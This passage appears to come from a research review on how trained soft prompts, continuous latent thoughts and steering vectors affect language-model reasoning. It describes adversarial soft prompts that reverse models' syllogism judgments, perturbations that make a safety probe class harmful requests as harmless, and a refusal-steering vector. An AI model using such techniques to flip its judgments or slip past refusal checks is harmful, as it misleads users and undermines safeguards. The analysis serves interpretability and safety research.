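The sum can also exceed 100% without any overlap because, for small differences between two distributions, KL divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the difference. Suppose the student starts 10 units from the teacher and the divergence is the square of the distance, or 100. One route alone moves the student 6 units closer, cutting the divergence to 16. The other alone moves it 2 units closer, cutting the divergence to 64. Together they move it 8 units closer, cutting the divergence to 4. The routes alone therefore achieve 84 and 36 of the full improvement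 of 96, or 87.5% and 37.5%, which add up to 125%.

The published figures fit this second explanation about as well as the first. Taking square roots of the divergences gives a move of about 0.20 for the direct route, 0.07 for the route through the input and 0.28 for both. The calculation is rough, but it means the 113% isn't good evidence of redundancy.

The direct route contributes more than the input route, both alone (80% of the improvement, compared with 33%) and when added to the other route (67%, compared with 20%). The researchers take this to mean that the soft prompt doesn't work mainly by changing how the model reads the question. But the "input" also includes the chat template, so some of the 33% may have passed through formatting tokens. When Loos and Eberle copied keys and values between models, they found that formatting tokens carried much of the effect.

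Response tokens attend to the soft prompt mainly in early full-attention layers. GPT-OSS alternates full-attention layers with sliding-window layers, where a token can attend only to recent positions, so most response tokens can't attend to the soft prompt in those layers.

In layer 5, the researchers also replaced what each response token took from the soft prompt with the average over all response tokens. When only response tokens could attend to the soft prompt, this cut the share kept from 80% to 28%. This rules out the simplest explanation, that the soft prompt adds the same fixed vector at every position in that layer. In the first layer of GPT-2, however, Petrov and colleagues had found that a ten-token prefix added nearly the same vector for every input.

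A single direction could still explain the result if response tokens receive different amounts of it, for example more at the end of a calculation than in the middle, because averaging removes differences in amount as well as content. The average may also be an unusual input for the later layers. Randomly swapping the contributions between response tokens would keep each one realistic and test whether it matters which token receives which contribution.

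All of these results come from one soft prompt, and the researchers give no confidence intervals. The gap between 80% and 33% is probably large enough to trust, but smaller differences may not be. The researchers masked all heads together or averaged over them, so the effect behind the 80% figure could depend on a handful of heads or on hundreds.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained separate soft prompts for mathematics, code, science and following instructions on a model derived from Qwen3-4B, then placed all four in the input. The score on AIME24 was 80.9% with the mathematics prompt alone and 80.5% with all four, although the other three added 768 soft tokens competing for attention in the softmax. Either the heads still gave the mathematics prompt enough weight, or its effect survived on less. Half of the training examples had unrelated text before the soft prompt, which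 may have helped. Removing the mathematics prompt from the set also lowered the score on GPQA, the science benchmark, by 6.5 points, so its effect seems to extend beyond mathematics to a general way of working.

### Soft prompts that reverse logical judgments

In *Logical Judgments Under Pressure*, Chen (2026) trained soft prompts to make models give wrong answers about syllogisms. A syllogism, such as "All R are Q, all Q are P, therefore all R are P", has two premises and a conclusion. In one task, the model judges whether the argument is valid, meaning the conclusion must be true if the premises are. In the other, it judges whether the three statements are satisfiable, meaning they can all be true together.

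Chen focused on changing the model's answer from "valid" to "invalid" or from "unsatisfiable" to "satisfiable". Extra premises can't make a valid argument invalid or make contradictory statements consistent. So a model that changes its answer in either of these ways can't be responding sensibly to new information in the soft prompt.

The soft prompts had 8 or 16 vectors and came before the whole prompt. The models answered at once, with reasoning turned off. Chen measured how often a soft prompt flipped answers that had been correct without it, and ran the same test with random vectors matched to the learned ones in total length:

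| Model | Reversal | Flipped by learned prompts | Flipped by random prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Unsatisfiable to satisfiable | 70.1–92.2% | 1.0–7.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Valid to invalid | 56.4–93.6% | 0.5–24.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Unsatisfiable to satisfiable | 42.7–58.5% | 2.6–5.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Valid to invalid | 90.6–99.0% | 0.0–4.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Unsatisfiable to satisfiable | 93.8% | 0.0% |
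| Qwen3-8B | Valid to invalid | 81.2% | 0.0% |

The ranges cover four ways of dividing the syllogisms into training and test sets. Qwen3-8B had one division, and the test used the same style of wording as training. Qwen3-8B's soft prompts flipped 53 to 72% of answers when the wording was new or the prompt was rephrased.

The effect clearly depends on the vectors' learned values, since the learned prompts had a larger effect in all 16 comparisons in Qwen3.6 and Gemma, by at least 37 points. Chen also generated 1,000 random prompts for each reversal in Qwen3.6 and kept the 20 that did best on a development set. On new syllogisms, these flipped an average of 2.3% of answers about satisfiability and 13.9% of answers about validity. The 24.0% in the table shows that some sets of random vectors have a sizeable effect.

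Each test set contained only six of the logical forms that Chen wanted to flip, in four wordings each, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the main conclusion doesn't depend on them.

Shuffling the learned vectors had very different effects in the three models. The table shows how far each kind of soft prompt moved the difference between the scores of the wrong and the right answer. The learned prompts had already flipped at least 75% of the chosen answers on the development set.

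| Model | Learned | Same vectors, shuffled | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 13.58 | 4.04 | −0.10 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.43 | 16.86 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 18.28 | 1.34 | 0.21 |

Shuffling the soft tokens preserved 87% of the prompt's effect in Qwen3-8B, 30% in Qwen3.6 and 7% in Gemma. Shuffling changes how far each token is from the question. It also changes the tokens' keys and values from the second layer on, because each token can attend to the ones before it. The vectors seem to work largely as an unordered set in Qwen3-8B, but analyzing each vector separately would leave most of the effect in Gemma unexplained.

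### A broad preference for one answer

In Qwen3.6 and Gemma, these soft prompts rarely made the model misjudge invalid arguments, although in Qwen3-8B they did so 16 to 18% of the time. In Qwen3.6, they flipped 72 to 90% of the targeted answers on the original data split and damaged at most 1.8% of the others. A model that always answered "invalid" would do even better on both measures, so these results alone don't show a precise attack on the model's logic.

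Training gave the soft prompts little reason to be more precise. Let $S$ be the valid arguments that the model judged correctly, $A$ all the examples that it judged correctly, $y_t$ the answer "invalid" and $y_x$ the correct answer for example $x$. The main loss was

$$\mathcal{L}(P) = -\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S}\log p(y_t \mid P, x) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A}\log p(y_x \mid P, x)$$

The first term rewards wrong answers about valid arguments, and the second rewards correct answers on all examples. Only 24 of the 256 logical forms are valid, so always answering "invalid" would satisfy the first term completely and the second on roughly nine in ten examples.

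Chen's tests suggest that the soft prompts mostly learned a general preference of this kind. With no soft prompt, adding 2 to the score of the wanted answer in Qwen3.6 flipped 75.0% of answers about unsatisfiable statements and 78.3% of those about valid arguments, without damaging any of the others. Chen randomly varied whether A or B stood for "valid", so the preference is for a meaning rather than a letter. It also seems specific to the task, since soft prompts trained on one task produced the corresponding reversal on the other at most 12.1% of the time in Qwen3.6 and 1.4% in Gemma.

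Training in the opposite directions gave weaker results. Soft prompts flipped "invalid" to "valid" in 31 to 40% of cases in Qwen3.6 and 18% in Gemma, and "satisfiable" to "unsatisfiable" in 25 to 33% of cases in Qwen3.6 and 8 to 10% in Gemma. Here the second term of the loss largely opposes the first, because most examples in the whole set have the answer that the soft prompt is meant to reverse. The weaker results may therefore come from the loss rather than from a limit on what soft prompts can do.

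However, a fixed bonus describes some models better than others. Chen fitted a separate straight line for each correct answer to predict the final score difference from the original one. On new examples, these lines explained 82 to 87% of the variation in Gemma, 55 to 76% in Qwen3.6 and 20 to 41% in Qwen3-8B. Among the answers that Chen was trying to flip, the lines explained almost none of the variation in either Qwen model. Both Qwen models do have a general pull towards one answer, but its strength depends on something about the example that nobody has identified.

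If this rival explanation is right, and a soft prompt mainly makes the model more likely to answer "invalid", the heads that carry its effect may have nothing to do with logic. They could resemble the writer heads that Gupta and colleagues found, which helped push models towards an option a user had suggested.

### Where restoring activations undoes the reversal

Chen next used activation patching on answers that the learned prompts had flipped. At one layer, activations from the run without the soft prompt replaced those in the run with it, at chosen positions in the text. The soft tokens themselves stayed as they were. The fraction of the change that a patch removes is

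$$R = \frac{M_{\text{prefixed}} - M_{\text{patched}}}{M_{\text{prefixed}} - M_{\text{unprefixed}}}$$

where $M$ is the score of the wrong answer minus that of the right one.

| Model | Layer patched | All prompt tokens | Final token before the answer | Syllogism tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 of 40 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32 of 36 | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53 of 60 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

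Restoring every prompt token removed 74 to 82% of the change, while restoring the syllogism removed almost none. The final token mattered only in Qwen3-8B.

The weak result for the final token is surprising, because the model's answer comes from that position. In Qwen3.6, the patch restored that token to its normal state after layer 35, but 95% of the change had returned by the end of layer 40. The last five layers must have brought it back from other positions. When Chen restored all the prompt tokens, the soft tokens were still available but only 20% of the change remained, so the soft tokens can't have supplied most of it alone. Much of it must have come from altered prompt tokens, perhaps those in the instructions or in the line that explains what A and B mean. Chen didn't patch those parts separately.

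The final token and the instructions could still both have carried the change, in the OR arrangement described by Heimersheim and Nanda. Patching every prompt token except the final one would help show whether they did.

The zeros for the syllogism tokens also don't show that the soft prompt leaves the model's understanding of the premises intact. By layer 35, other positions may already contain the relevant information from the premises. If the soft prompt had distorted the premises in layer 10, restoring them at layer 35 could come too late to help. Chen therefore doesn't claim to have found the circuit responsible or to have shown that the soft prompt disrupts the underlying logic.

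### Comparing the two studies

The 80% for response tokens in GPT-OSS and the 80% for prompt tokens in Qwen3.6 come from different interventions, which may be why they seem to conflict. In GPT-OSS, masking showed that the soft prompt worked mainly without going through the input. Masking blocks one route in every layer and leaves the other open. In Qwen3.6, restoring the input by patching removed most of the effect. Patching at a late layer erases everything that has built up at the chosen positions, whichever route it took.

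The tasks also differ: a long solution contains thousands of response tokens that can each attend to the soft prompt, whereas in Chen's test the answer is produced at the last prompt token. Restoring all the prompt tokens therefore also removes the soft prompt's direct effect on that position. Masking attention from only the final token in Chen's models would give a figure closer to the one for GPT-OSS.

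Chen's answer-bonus test would also be useful for the mathematics prompt. One could add a fixed bonus to the scores of "But", "Check" and the question mark, subtract a fixed amount from those of "So" and "Thus", and measure how much of the gap to the teacher this closes. If it closed most of the gap, the soft prompt's effect would be largely a preference for certain words. The layer-5 result makes a constant effect of this kind less likely, but it concerns one layer's internal vectors, not the final word scores.

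Conversely, Chen's soft prompts have not been tested on long reasoning. Soft prompts selected on the development set flipped 67 to 100% of generated answers, depending on the model and task, but the models could write at most 32 tokens. If Qwen3-8B first worked through the premises in thinking mode, the bias towards "invalid" might have less effect on its answer, or it might shape the reasoning as well.

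### From positions to individual heads

No published study appears to have used interventions to trace a trained soft prompt's effect on reasoning to individual attention heads. Liu and colleagues analyse specific heads, but in T5-Base, with soft prompts for language-understanding tasks. The nearest experiment, in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), uses a written control token, the empty think tags that switch Qwen3 out of thinking mode.

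Attention to the tags was concentrated in a few heads. About 90% of heads gave them less than 1% of their attention, and only five to seven heads in each model gave them 10% or more. Zhu and colleagues had the models read no-think answers to AIME problems and blocked attention from the answer to the tags in selected heads. They then measured how much of the KL gap between the model's no-think and thinking predictions this closed:

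| Heads in which attention to the tags was blocked | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heads | 89% | 85% | 90% |
| The 5% that attend most to the tags | 72% | 74% | 77% |
| A random 5% | 3% | 6% | 3% |
| The 1% that attend most to the tags | 53% | 42% | 25% |
| A random 1% | 0% | 1% | 0% |

In Qwen3-8B, 5% of the heads is about 58 and 1% is about 12. The no-think predictions therefore depend heavily on what a few dozen heads take from the tags, and in this case ranking heads by attention did find ones that affect the predictions. The random heads are a weak control because most of them hardly attend to the tags, so blocking them removes very little. The models also processed finished text, so the experiment doesn't show whether blocking the top-ranked heads would make the model write longer or more accurate solutions.

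Zhu and colleagues also studied what changes inside Qwen3 when reinforcement learning improves its no-think answers. They copied the output of one head at a time from the trained model into the original. In Qwen3-8B, head 19 of layer 18 alone produced 44% of the internal shift towards thinking mode that training had caused. In Qwen3-4B, the head at the same position produced 37%. Both heads gave roughly a quarter or more of their attention to the empty tags. The figures held on answers that the researchers had not used to rank the heads.

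A coarser intervention, applied while Qwen3-8B wrote its answers, tested the effect on accuracy. Training had raised accuracy from 18.9% to 41.1%. Returning eight directions in the residual stream to their original values, in all but the last layer, lowered it to 24.4%, removing 75% of the gain. Much of the gain from reinforcement learning therefore seems to have come from access to a way of reasoning that the model already had. The mathematics prompt supports this, since it recovered most of its teacher's advantage without changing any weights.

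The same blocking test would work on a soft prompt, with two complications. Unlike the think tags, a soft prompt at the start also affects the response indirectly through the question tokens, and blocking attention from response tokens to the soft prompt would not remove that effect. Response tokens also seem to differ in what information they take from the soft prompt, or how much, so ranking heads by average attention could miss one that attends to the soft prompt only where the model is about to check a result.

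A shorter soft prompt would make the search easier. With 2 soft tokens, a researcher could block each one separately in every shortlisted head, which would be impractical with 256. In a separate test on GPT-OSS, *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* reports that 2 soft tokens recovered 51% of the teacher's gain in accuracy, 8 recovered 74% and 32 recovered 90%.

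## Continuous tokens that the model generates while reasoning

A soft prompt is fixed before the model receives a question, whereas a model that reasons in continuous thoughts generates new vectors for each question. Researchers can therefore swap these vectors between questions to test whether the answer depends on their content or only on their presence.

### How a model makes them

When a model reasons in words, it picks a token at each step and takes that token's embedding as the next input. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, skipped the choice of a word. In their method, Coconut, the final-layer vector $h_t$ at one position becomes the input $x_{t+1}$ at the next:

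$$x_{t+1} = h_t$$

A marker after the question starts this mode. After a fixed number of steps, often five or six, another marker ends it and the model writes its answer in words.

Hao and colleagues trained the model in stages, starting with ordinary written solutions. At stage $k$, they replaced the first $k$ written steps with continuous thoughts, and they continued until no written steps were left. The loss covers only the remaining text, so a thought only has to help the model predict that text and need not encode the step it replaced.

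Soft Thinking needs no training. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Thinking*, build each input by mixing word embeddings according to the model's own probabilities:

$$x_{t+1} = \sum_k p_k\, e_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of token $k$ and $e_k$ is its embedding. If the model gives "add" a probability of 0.7 and "multiply" 0.3, the next input is 0.7 times the embedding of "add" plus 0.3 times the embedding of "multiply". In practice, the method drops unlikely tokens before mixing. It also stops the reasoning once the model has been very confident for several consecutive steps, because long runs on these unfamiliar inputs can make the model repeat itself.

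| | Soft prompt | Coconut | Soft Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| What training changes | The vectors | The model's weights | Nothing |
| Same vectors for every question | Yes | No | No |
| Possible vectors | Any | Final-layer outputs | Mixtures of word embeddings |

The second row matters most for interpretation. If a researcher replaces a model's thoughts with the same vectors for every question and accuracy doesn't drop, a soft prompt could do everything the thoughts did.

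### Perturbing and swapping Coconut's thoughts

In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on ProntoQA, a set of logic puzzles. The models could reason either in words or with five continuous thoughts.

The first test used harmful requests. Zhang, Tang and colleagues trained a probe in each layer to tell harmful instructions from harmless ones. They then moved the vectors at the reasoning positions just far enough for the probe to class them as harmless, and had GPT-4o judge whether the model's response had changed as intended. Perturbing the written reasoning worked 50% of the time in LLaMA 3 8B and 58% in LLaMA 2 7B, while perturbing the continuous thoughts worked 5% and 0% of the time. In Qwen 2.5 7B the two rates were close, at 12% and 10%. However, written reasoning usually has many more than five tokens, so it offers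 more positions to perturb.

The second test swapped the reasoning between questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

| Model | Written reasoning: accuracy before and after swap | Answers changed | Thoughts: accuracy before and after swap | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 62.8%, 43.4% | 52.8% | 60.9%, 61.0% | 17.9% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 75.2%, 25.3% | 73.1% | 39.7%, 40.6% | 7.8% |
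| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2%, 37.3% | 62.3% | 71.3%, 69.9% | 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5%, 23.7% | 74.9% | 74.4%, 71.0% | 23.1% |

(The 75.2% for LLaMA 2 is the same as Qwen 2.5's and surprisingly high for such an old model, so it may be a copying error.)

Zhang, Tang and colleagues conclude that the thoughts are placeholders and that the base model answers the questions without using them. That seems mostly right for these models on this test, although 8 to 23% of answers did change. But the models learned to produce thoughts on logic puzzles and were then tested on general knowledge, so they had not been trained to put anything useful for MMLU in their thoughts. Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) point out this mismatch in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* The comparison with written reasoning is also harsh, since a written chain copied from another question may end by naming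 the wrong option.

### Replacements in models that reason about images

Viveiros and colleagues ran a similar test on four models that answer questions about pictures. Training pushes these models' thoughts towards target vectors derived from a helper image, usually a crop of the relevant part of the picture. An image encoder produces the targets for LVR and LanteRn, while a teacher model given the helper image produces them for Monet and ILVR. The table shows accuracy on VisCoT, the main training source for three of the four models, when different vectors replace the thoughts. RL stands for reinforcement learning.

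| Vectors supplied | ILVR | LVR | LanteRn, after RL | Monet, before RL | Monet, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own thoughts | 62% | 73% | 83% | 76% | 83% |
| Crop of an unrelated image | 64% | 73% | 82% | 75% | 81% |
| Random noise | 61% | 74% | 82% | 71% | 82% |
| Zeros | 59% | 76% | 82% | 41% | 85% |
| None | 60% | 78% | 82% | 78% | 83% |
| The correct crop | 63% | 77% | 83% | 77% | 86% |

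The only large drop came from feeding zeros to the version of Monet from before reinforcement learning. Lost information can't explain the drop, because the same model scored 78% with no thoughts. Zeros are probably so unlike its normal inputs that they disrupt the later computation.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*. When they replaced every thought in Monet with one shared vector, accuracy rose by 0.5% on one benchmark and fell by 1.0% and 0.7% on two others. In Mirage, a model trained to plan routes, replacing the thoughts with noise of the same mean and spread made little difference. Only values close to zero made the model collapse into repeating itself, and only in the version from the second training stage.

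Swapping thoughts is a weak test if they are nearly identical to begin with, and in these models they often are. Li and colleagues found that thoughts barely varied with the question and became more alike as reasoning went on. In LanteRn, the average cosine similarity between thoughts for different questions was 0.97 to 0.98. The last row of the table therefore adds useful evidence. Even when Viveiros and colleagues supplied the target vectors for the correct crop, accuracy rose by no more than 4 points, so the models also made little use of good content.

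Viveiros and colleagues blame the training data, because a model that has the whole picture gains little from a crop of it. To test this, they retrained LanteRn with the relevant region masked in the picture and available only through the vectors. Accuracy was 75% with the correct vectors and 59 to 61% with the replacements. They also built a puzzle about rotating Tetris-like shapes, with a helper image showing the rotation. The model solved 86% of the puzzles with the correct vectors and 25 to 30% with uninformative ones, where guessing gives 25%. It had learned to use the content of the vectors but not to produce it, since it solved only 33% with vectors it generated itself.

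### A position that matters and content that doesn't

Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CALR*, found a model that fails without its thoughts but works just as well with another problem's. The model, RoT, learns from written solutions that have been turned into images. They compared it with DLR, which uses codes from a fixed set instead of free vectors:

| Change to the thoughts | RoT accuracy | DLR accuracy |
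|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 53% |
| Thoughts from another problem | 42% | About 53% |
| Constant vectors | 43% | About 53% |
| Random vectors of the same length | 1% | 52% |
| Deleted | 1% | 51% |

DLR bypasses the continuous tokens it generates. RoT needs suitable vectors in those positions, but the vectors need not relate to the problem. Wei and colleagues describe these vectors as interchangeable control signals, a description that also fits soft prompts.

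Filling RoT's positions with random vectors was as bad as deleting them, so occupying the positions isn't enough. RoT needs content of a familiar kind, though it need not be about the question. Replacing the vectors with noise or zeros can't show whether a method needs content about the question. *Thought Blocks* (2026), for instance, gives Qwen3-8B vectors generated by a "writer" and reports lower performance in all eleven benchmark configurations when zeros or random vectors replace them. It concludes that the generated content is important, but RoT would have passed that test too. Vectors from another problem would have been a better replacement, because they are of a familiar kind but not about the question.

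### Evidence that thoughts carry reasoning

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about Coconut and CODI, that their continuous thoughts are compressed but faithful encodings of reasoning steps. They worked with models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, mainly on school mathematics.

Their probes compare thoughts with the hidden vectors at the end of each step in a written solution. A trained linear map from thoughts to these vectors gave good approximations, with cosine similarity 0.61 higher than without the map. When they converted thoughts directly into words, the top word matched the corresponding written step 38% of the time. So the thoughts contain information about the solution, but a probe can't show that the model uses it.

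They also intervened on the thoughts:

| Intervention | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Remove all thoughts | 10.7% |
| Keep only the first | 8.7% |
| Rotate an early thought towards an answer-supporting vector | 21.5% |
| Move an early thought along the gradient for the correct answer | 24.1% |
| Insert all the thoughts from another problem | 2.5% |
| Insert written reasoning from another problem | 95.0% |

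These results don't prove that the thoughts guide the answer, although Chang and colleagues read them that way. Removing every thought left nearly 90% of answers unchanged, and exchanging the thoughts changed fewer answers than removing them did. This is a milder form of the pattern in RoT. The targeted edits had larger effects, but they search for a direction that will change the answer. They show that a thought can influence the output, a weak claim that attention scaling also supports.

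Chang and colleagues rely most on another measure of the exchange, a "directional" score, which is 48.3% for thoughts and 30.0% for written reasoning. They conclude that thoughts transfer a plan from one problem to another. If the score is the share of cases in which the other problem's answer became more likely, 48.3% is about chance level.

Better evidence comes from *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026), which studies tasks where each result feeds into the next. Blocking the answer's attention to the thoughts and the markers around them cut accuracy to 3.8%, but this shows only that those positions matter. In another experiment, changing an early number in the problem made the model go wrong, and restoring the first three thoughts from the original run recovered much of the accuracy. The thoughts therefore did carry an intermediate result in these tasks.

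### Model, task or training

The task makes a large difference. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, trained versions of GPT-2 on ProsQA, a puzzle about following chains of "every X is a Y" statements, and on school arithmetic. They then removed the thoughts:

| Method | ProsQA, with and without thoughts | Arithmetic, with and without thoughts |
|---|---|---|
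| Coconut | 98.0%, 97.8% | 35.7%, 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0%, 80.0% | 41.8%, 25.6% |
| Learned tokens, same for every question | 95.4%, 95.6% | 26.4%, 21.4% |
| Coconut with training stages mixed | 96.0%, 91.8% | 30.8%, 39.1% |

The third method resembles a soft prompt, except that training also updated the model's weights. On ProsQA it came within 3 points of Coconut, so computing vectors for each question added little. On arithmetic the gap was 9 points.

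Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, found the same split between logic and arithmetic. In arithmetic, they could also decode a correct written solution from the thoughts for 65 to 93% of the problems that the models got right.

But a model can rely on its continuous thoughts even when they add little to its accuracy. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models that could answer directly, with written reasoning, or with continuous thoughts. On arithmetic, answering with continuous thoughts scored between 5.9 points higher and 2.4 points lower than answering directly, depending on the model and method. Coconut's fall from 35.7% to 7.7% may therefore be partly because training gave the model little practice at answering without them.

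The effect of removing the thoughts also depends on training, even when the model and task stay the same. The last row of the table shows Coconut trained with examples from other stages mixed in 30% of the time. On arithmetic, this version did better without its thoughts, whereas ordinary Coconut nearly stopped working without them.

*The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) compares pretrained models with models trained from scratch. In four pretrained models of 124 million to 1.7 billion parameters, removing the continuous thoughts lowered accuracy on ProsQA by at most 1 point. In a two-layer model trained from scratch, it lowered accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8%. The two-layer model used a simplified version of the puzzle and a different curriculum, so pretraining isn't the only difference. Still, it's plausible that a pretrained model can often find the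 answer while processing the question, and so gains little from learning to use the thoughts.

Task and training thus explain much of the disagreement, but the role of model size is less clear. Removing thoughts hurt GPT-2 far more on arithmetic than it hurt Chang and colleagues' larger models, but the studies differ in too many other ways to compare them directly.

### Mixed embeddings in Soft Thinking

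Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also tested whether a Soft Thinking mixture keeps several possibilities open. At every 50th step, they ran the model twice, once with the mixture and once with only its most probable word, leaving all earlier inputs unchanged. At five layers, they compared the two runs' hidden vectors and the word probabilities computed from them.

The two runs were nearly identical. In QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen family, the average cosine similarity was 0.996. The KL divergence between the word probabilities never rose much above 0.1 and was around 0.0001 in the middle layers.

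The makeup of the mixtures explains much of this. Their average entropy was 0.18, about that of a mixture with 96% of one word and 4% of another, so the replacement usually changed very little. When the mixtures did contain real uncertainty, it was often between punctuation marks or prepositions rather than between ways of solving the problem. An average could still hide a few important steps, so separate results for the most evenly mixed inputs would help. Small differences might also add up over thousands of steps, and testing one input at a time can't detect that.

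Zhang, He and colleagues report that QwQ-32B's average score over four benchmarks rose from 83.8% to 86.3% with Soft Thinking. Part of this gain may come from no longer choosing words at random, because ordinary reasoning that always takes the most probable word reached 84.7%. On AIME24, Soft Thinking scored 83.3% and that baseline scored 80.0%, a difference of one question in 30.

### Testing what a head takes from a thought

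Wei and colleagues found that RoT attends substantially to its thoughts, although those thoughts are not specific to the problem being solved. The heads that attend to them are therefore not retrieving the model's reasoning, even though a ranking by attention would probably pick out such heads and blocking enough of them might well ruin the answers. The higher attention lift of MUX's continuous thoughts may not be evidence of retrieved reasoning either.

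Replacing the content can settle this for a particular head. The researcher keeps the head's attention weights and swaps in the thoughts' value vectors from another question. If $T$ is the set of thought positions and $v'_j$ the new value vectors, the head's output becomes

$$o'_i = o_i + \sum_{j \in T} a_{ij}\,(v'_j - v_j)$$

Suppose a head gives half its attention to a thought with a value of 20 and half to words that average 5, so its output is 12.5. Masking the thought lowers the output to 5. Replacing the thought's value with 19, taken from another question, lowers the output only to 12. The thought contributes most of the head's output, but nearly all of that contribution would be the same for any question.

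The swap is only informative if the thoughts differ between questions, so it's worth measuring their similarity first. The model's behaviour also needs to be checked, because a small change in one head's output can still affect later layers.

The right replacement for a soft token depends on whether it comes before or after the question. A soft prompt before the question has the same value vectors for every question, so swapping them between questions changes nothing. Replacing it with norm-matched random tokens can show whether its learned content matters, and replacing it with a soft prompt trained for another behaviour can show whether that content is specific to the behaviour being studied. For a steering token after the question, swapping value vectors between questions would show whether a head uses information the token has picked up from the question or only the part of the token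 that stays the same across questions.

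## Explanations that do not rest on attention weights

A learned vector can change how a model reasons while barely changing its attention weights. The clearest examples are steering vectors, which researchers add to the residual stream at existing positions instead of giving them their own positions. In such cases, the explanation has to come from value vectors, MLP layers or the output.

### Steering vectors trained to improve reasoning

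Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, trained steering vectors with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. They chose one layer of a frozen model and added the same trainable vector to that layer's output at every position. The table shows average accuracy on six benchmarks.

| Where they added a vector | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
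|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| Last layer | 29.4% | 14.7% |
| Second-to-last layer | 36.9% | 20.1% |
| Best single layer | 40.1% | 24.7% |
| Every layer, with a separate vector for each | 42.9% | 25.8% |
| Full fine-tuning, for comparison | 43.8% | 26.4% |

The last-layer vector closes about half of Qwen's gap to full fine-tuning, even though no attention head comes after it. It can only add a roughly fixed bonus to each word's score. When Sinii and colleagues multiplied the vector by the matrix that produces word scores, "To" scored highest. Across 1,000 problems, the vector also raised the probability of "To" more than that of any other word, almost entirely at the first word of the answer.

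The effect is uneven because a fixed bonus raises a word's probability most when the word is already plausible. Adding 2 to a word's score raises a probability of 10% to about 45%, but a probability of 0.001% to only about 0.007%.

Sinii and colleagues then removed the vector and put "To" at the start of each answer. Qwen's accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. COMPASS steered Llama towards the same opening word, and "Okay" has a similar effect in Qwen3.

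In Llama the last-layer vector favours "Step", and its benefit is doubtful. The scores in the table come from sampling, where the model picks words at random according to their probabilities. When it always picked the most probable word instead, Llama scored 21.5% without the vector and 21.6% with it, so the vector may help only by making the sampling less erratic. In Qwen the vector raises the score both with and without sampling, and without sampling the score rises from 24.8% to 38.7%.

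### Separating attention from the MLP

A vector added at the second-to-last layer passes through one more set of attention heads and one more MLP. Sinii and colleagues tested which of these its effect depends on by adding the vector at later points. When it skipped the whole final layer, it did about as well as the last-layer vector. When it skipped only the attention heads and went through the MLP, it kept over half of its gain in Qwen and about 70% in Llama.

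Further tests fed the vector to the queries, keys or values of one head at a time. Feeding it to the values of head 1 recovered all of the remaining accuracy gain in Qwen, while feeding it to the queries or keys made little difference in any head.

Head 1 passes on the vector no matter where it attends. If $r$ is the steering vector, and we ignore normalisation, adding it at every position changes the head's output to

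$$o'_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,(v_j + rW^V) = o_i + rW^V$$

because the attention weights sum to 1. The head adds the same vector $rW^V$ whether it attends to the question, the last word or an attention sink, so its heat map can't reveal this contribution. Sinii and colleagues also trained a new vector in the gap between the attention heads and the MLP, and Qwen reached 38.8%, at least as good as the original.

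In Llama, no single head supplied the missing 30%. A vector trained at a point after the final layer's attention heads still reached 19.9%, compared with the original's 20.1%, so a vector can work almost as well without that layer's attention. The original vector may still work through it, however. Small changes in the attention patterns of many heads could contribute, and tests on one head at a time would miss them.

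In both models, the vectors that work best act in earlier layers, and Sinii and colleagues leave open how they work. The "To" explanation can't be assumed to apply to them, because an early vector doesn't simply turn into a later one as it passes through the network. By the last layer of Qwen, the change caused by the layer-14 vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.15 with the last-layer vector.

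### Freezing attention weights

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) tested attention patterns more directly in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, using a vector that makes a model more or less likely to refuse a request. The vector is the difference between the model's average internal vectors on harmful and harmless requests. They added it at every position in one middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-8B.

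Before each new word, they ran the model without the steering vector and recorded its attention weights, then ran it with the vector but forced every head to use the recorded weights. They did the same with value vectors. In two further tests, they subtracted the steering vector from the input to the value matrices or the MLP layers.

| What the steering vector could not change | Average loss of steering effect |
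|---|---|
| Attention weights | 9% |
| Value vectors | 64% |
| Value vectors, direct effect only | 47% |
| MLP layers, direct effect only | 45% |

The losses overlap, so they aren't separate shares of the effect. But the large gap between 9% and 64% indicates that the vector works mostly by changing what heads copy and very little by changing where they attend.

Part of the reason is algebraic. Suppose the steering vector adds $d$ to every query and $c$ to every key. The score for position $j$ becomes

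$$(q_i + d)\cdot(k_j + c) = q_i\cdot k_j + d\cdot k_j + (q_i + d)\cdot c$$

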